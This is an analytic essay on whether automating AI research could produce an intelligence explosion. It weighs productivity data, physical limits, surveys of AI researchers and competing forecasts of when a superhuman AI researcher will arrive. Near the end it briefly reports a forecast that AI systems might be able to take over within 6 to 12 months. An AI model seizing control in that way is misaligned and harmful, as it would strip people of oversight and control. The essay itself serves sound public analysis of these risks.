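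The latest American figures show no clear break with the past. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. But quarterly figures jump about, as Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, and growth over the whole year was 2.4%. The longer record puts that in perspective:

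| Period | Annual growth in output per hour |
|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |
| Late 2007 to late 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |

Productivity has therefore grown faster than in the weak years before the pandemic, but barely faster than its long-run average. Revisions can be larger than that difference. The bureau's earlier release, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, put the latest yearly growth 0.3 percentage points lower. In manufacturing, output per hour fell 0.1% over the year.

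These numbers are good evidence against the idea that AI has already transformed the economy, and they are well below the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation starts. But they are a poor measure of the pace of research, because a discovery made this year may take a decade to affect output per hour, and a sudden gain from AI would at first be hard to tell from an ordinary good year.

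### Physical limits

Even with full automation and eager customers, people or robots still have to build things and power them. Electricity is the nearest constraint on computing. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could grow about 10,000-fold before reaching limits on power and other inputs. At the recent growth rate of 4.5-fold a year, that would take about six years.

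The known laws of physics leave room for much more efficient computer chips. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A chip that draws 1,000 watts and does 10^15 calculations a second uses about 350 million times as much energy for each calculation. Since one calculation may erase thousands of bits, conventional chips could perhaps become about 100,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit. Engineers may run into other obstacles long before then, because transistors are already close to the size of atoms.

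Energy use is also far from its limit. People use about 0.01% as much energy as the Earth receives in sunlight, according to MacAskill and Moorhouse, and could use 100 times more by covering less than 2% of the oceans or deserts with solar panels. Waste heat would eventually become a problem. If fusion plants produced half as much power as the Earth gets from the Sun, the planet would warm by tens of degrees. That is about 5,000 times today's energy use, a level an economy would reach in a little over 12 years if its energy use doubled every year. Further growth in energy use would have to happen in space.

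For the next few decades, the most important constraint is how fast people and robots can build. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, once robots can do the work, factories could produce enough new factories and robots to double output every few years or even every few months. They suggest that output may eventually double in days or weeks, because some living things reproduce that fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* likewise argues that neither scarce resources nor construction delays would prevent rapid growth once machines had replaced human labour.

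Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives the chance that each of three feedback loops could keep AI progress accelerating: about 50% for better software by itself, 65% for better chip designs and 80% for producing more chips. The last loop is the most likely to work but also the slowest to start, because it needs new factories.

An economy growing 3% a year doubles a little over four times in a century. An industrial base that doubled every two years could match that in less than nine years, about 12 times as fast. Fitting three centuries of 3% growth into three days would require doubling every five and a half hours, several times faster than the most optimistic of these estimates.

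## Surveys and forecasts of an acceleration

How much technological progress could speed up depends on things nobody has measured well, such as how many research tasks will still need people. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked AI researchers for their best guesses in four surveys since 2016, using nearly the same questions each time.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed everyone it could reach who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports the answers to three questions about an intelligence explosion, each put to a different random group.

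In one group, 299 people judged a two-part argument. First, if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. Second, within five years the resulting loop could make technology advance more than ten times as fast. They rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
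|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The median answer falls just inside the "about even" band, because 47% of respondents chose a lower band. If answers were spread evenly within each band, the median would be about 43%. With 299 respondents, the shares could easily be off by five percentage points, so it isn't clear that most AI researchers would give the argument even odds.

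The word "could" also makes the answers harder to interpret, since someone might accept that the loop could have this effect without expecting it to. A second group of 298 people got a more direct question. They had to suppose that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and estimate the chance that technology would then improve dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten. The median answer was 20% within two years and 80% within thirty. The two groups' answers are fairly consistent, because a constant yearly chance that gives 20% over two years gives 43% over five.

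These opinions hardly changed in seven years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same median answers to the second question in the 2016 survey. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports that the year by which researchers saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 a year later. So researchers came to expect automation sooner without becoming more confident that a rapid acceleration would follow.

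Neither kind of answer deserves much weight as a precise estimate. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date given for a 50% chance was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people, so the results don't come mainly from enthusiasts, but most are probably quick guesses.

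The 2023 survey responses are also old, from before AI wrote much of the code at AI companies. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" at the end of October 2025.

### The split between companies and universities

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could repeatedly improve themselves.

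The participants disagreed much more about what would follow. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through steady improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles that would require new ideas, and were more sceptical of explosive growth. Participants raised compute as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants, including optimists and sceptics, distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having the ideas to be harder to automate.

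Participants explained the split in several ways. People at the companies said they had watched objections to rapid progress fail one after another, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss self-improving AI. One academic said that raising the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies gain from impressing investors.

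All of these explanations could be true at once, so we can't infer from the split which side is right. Company researchers see better evidence about current systems, but that advantage matters less for predicting whether progress will keep accelerating after automation, which nobody has observed.

The study is useful for the reasons participants gave for their opinions, but it doesn't reliably show how common each opinion is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of them by searching for papers on "intelligence explosion" and similar terms. People who have written about an idea are more likely to take it seriously, even if some of them wrote to criticise it.

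### Forecasts of automation

In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% or greater chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a system might train a successor well below the level of the leading models.

He relied mostly on public tests. For example, the best AI score on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. AI did worse at giving small language models their final stage of training, a task closer to building a successor. The models trained by the best AI systems scored 25 to 28%, while those trained by people scored 51%.

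Clark doubted that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it might not need to, because most AI research is unglamorous engineering. He expected uncreative systems to advance AI more slowly than creative ones. His forecast could therefore come true without an acceleration if, for example, a company replaced its researchers with AI systems that made progress at the same pace for less money.

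The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects automation sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

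The biggest influence on this forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical pace. They then used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
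| Extend the growing gain in productivity from each capability point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further speed-up from automation. The forecast for 2027 therefore depends only on recent trends continuing for another year, not on an intelligence explosion. But the methods are less independent than they look in the table, because several use data from Anthropic.

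The forecast about white-collar work depends on what happens after AI research is automated. Suppose there is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. For there to be a 50% chance that all white-collar work is automated by then, that automation would have to follow in time in about 70% of the cases where the superhuman researcher is developed.

### The case for slower progress

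Karthik Tadepalli, who modelled efficiency and capability separately, thinks that second step is the weak one. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only AI research. Other kinds of work may require data that AI systems can't collect quickly, and faster progress at Anthropic is no evidence about that.

Tadepalli also thinks METR gave AI too much of the credit. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. He considers faster growth in experimental compute extremely likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more experiments to run. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute would by itself make overall progress 1.24 times as fast.

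Tadepalli also disputes the productivity figures. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported by October 2026 that AI made their own work up to 12 times as fast. He calculates that if the gain were even sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its compute, to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025. Tadepalli calculates from those answers that researchers work only 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10 to 12%.

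The OpenAI question is better than a poll that asks people to estimate a multiple, because it makes them consider what they would give up. It measures only the gain since GPT-5.2, but that is roughly the period in which METR found the acceleration. Combining Tadepalli's two effects gives progress about 1.4 times as fast. That is well below METR's main estimate, though it equals the figure METR got when it included other developers' models. Tadepalli expects the true productivity gain to be higher than OpenAI's answers imply.

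His argument about Google DeepMind is more speculative. The company seemed to have fallen behind, then released models that compete with the best. If better internal models were the key to faster progress, the company should have had trouble catching up. But Google has enormous resources, and its rivals may still have better models that they haven't released.

Tadepalli doesn't offer his own date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes a position between the two, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows AI development.

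These forecasts answer different questions, and only some of them concern acceleration:

| Forecast | Event | Estimate | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 | Automation |
| AI Impacts | Technology advances over ten times faster within five years of AI doing nearly all research | About even | Acceleration after automation |
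| Clark | AI can build its successor without people | 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Automation |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Automation |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Both |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Automation |

Multiplying Clark's 60% by the survey's 43% gives only about a 26% chance of a tenfold acceleration by the end of 2033. Even that is too high, because Clark's forecast covers only AI research, whereas the survey's figure is conditional on AI doing nearly all research of every kind.

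### How earlier forecasts turned out

The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. Its best-known work, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development during 2027. The year was the single most likely one in the authors' view, not the midpoint of their expectations. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028 by publication, and that his co-authors' medians were later still. His dates have since moved in both directions, though the event he was forecasting also changed:

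| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 |
| Around the start of 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | AI worth more to a company than all its programmers | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even odds before 2029 |
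| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |

The April change comes from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). It is sensible to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, but revisions this large suggest that any single date should carry a wide margin of error.

Progress was at first slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to 75% in July after more data came in. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the average relied heavily on test scores and data centre construction. AI's boost to productivity, which matters more for a feedback loop, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. By November, Lifland and colleagues judged the speed-up from AI to be five months ahead of the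 scenario, though part of that reversal may come from the change of measure.

In August, the same group had underestimated the pace of progress. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their forecast dates had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's report three months later.

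So either the model was badly wrong or METR's guess is too high. If METR had a 50% chance of reporting such a speed-up when it was real and a 5% chance when it wasn't, someone who initially gave the speed-up a 4% probability should have raised that to about 29%. Lifland and colleagues went further because they concluded that their model was wrong, although they couldn't establish why.

Forecasts by AI researchers in general have also been too late in at least one field. Those surveyed in 2023 expected AI to solve a long-standing problem in mathematics 20 years after it wrote a best-selling novel, and so in the 2040s at the earliest. But OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and in November Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude.

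It is too early to judge the more cautious forecasts about AI research. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) argued that full automation before 2028 would mostly require a breakthrough that departed from existing trends. The first test will probably be Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027, which roughly means the system described in Amodei's essay that outperforms Nobel Prize winners. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considered this unlikely. That seems right, since in November 2026 the best public models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

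### Many forecasters, little independent evidence

The forecasts of late 2026 largely come from people who read the same METR report. Mowshowitz describes a wave of revised forecasts after METR published it, including a prediction by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months. If METR overestimated the speed-up, many of these forecasters made the same mistake. Outsiders can't check for this error without the redacted evidence.

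Forecasters also share models and co-authors. Lifland and colleagues use a simple model by Tom Davidson as one of their checks, and Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's. Davidson, his collaborator Daniel Eth, Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki all co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues. Because of this overlap, the forecasters' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

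The forecasters have different incentives. A company can attract investors by predicting that its systems will soon do research, though it may also attract regulation. Clark calls his conclusion reluctant and cites public evidence, so readers can check his reasoning. Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI, and short timelines make their case more urgent. They also publish the forecasts they got wrong, which is a better reason to take them seriously than how confident any single forecast is.

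Researchers can learn more from forecasters by asking them in advance how they would respond to particular evidence. METR (2025) did this with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking eight AI forecasting experts and ten people with strong general forecasting records what they would expect after various hypothetical test results. If more forecasters had given such answers before METR's visit to Anthropic, it would now be easier to tell whether they had reacted to the findings or to one another.
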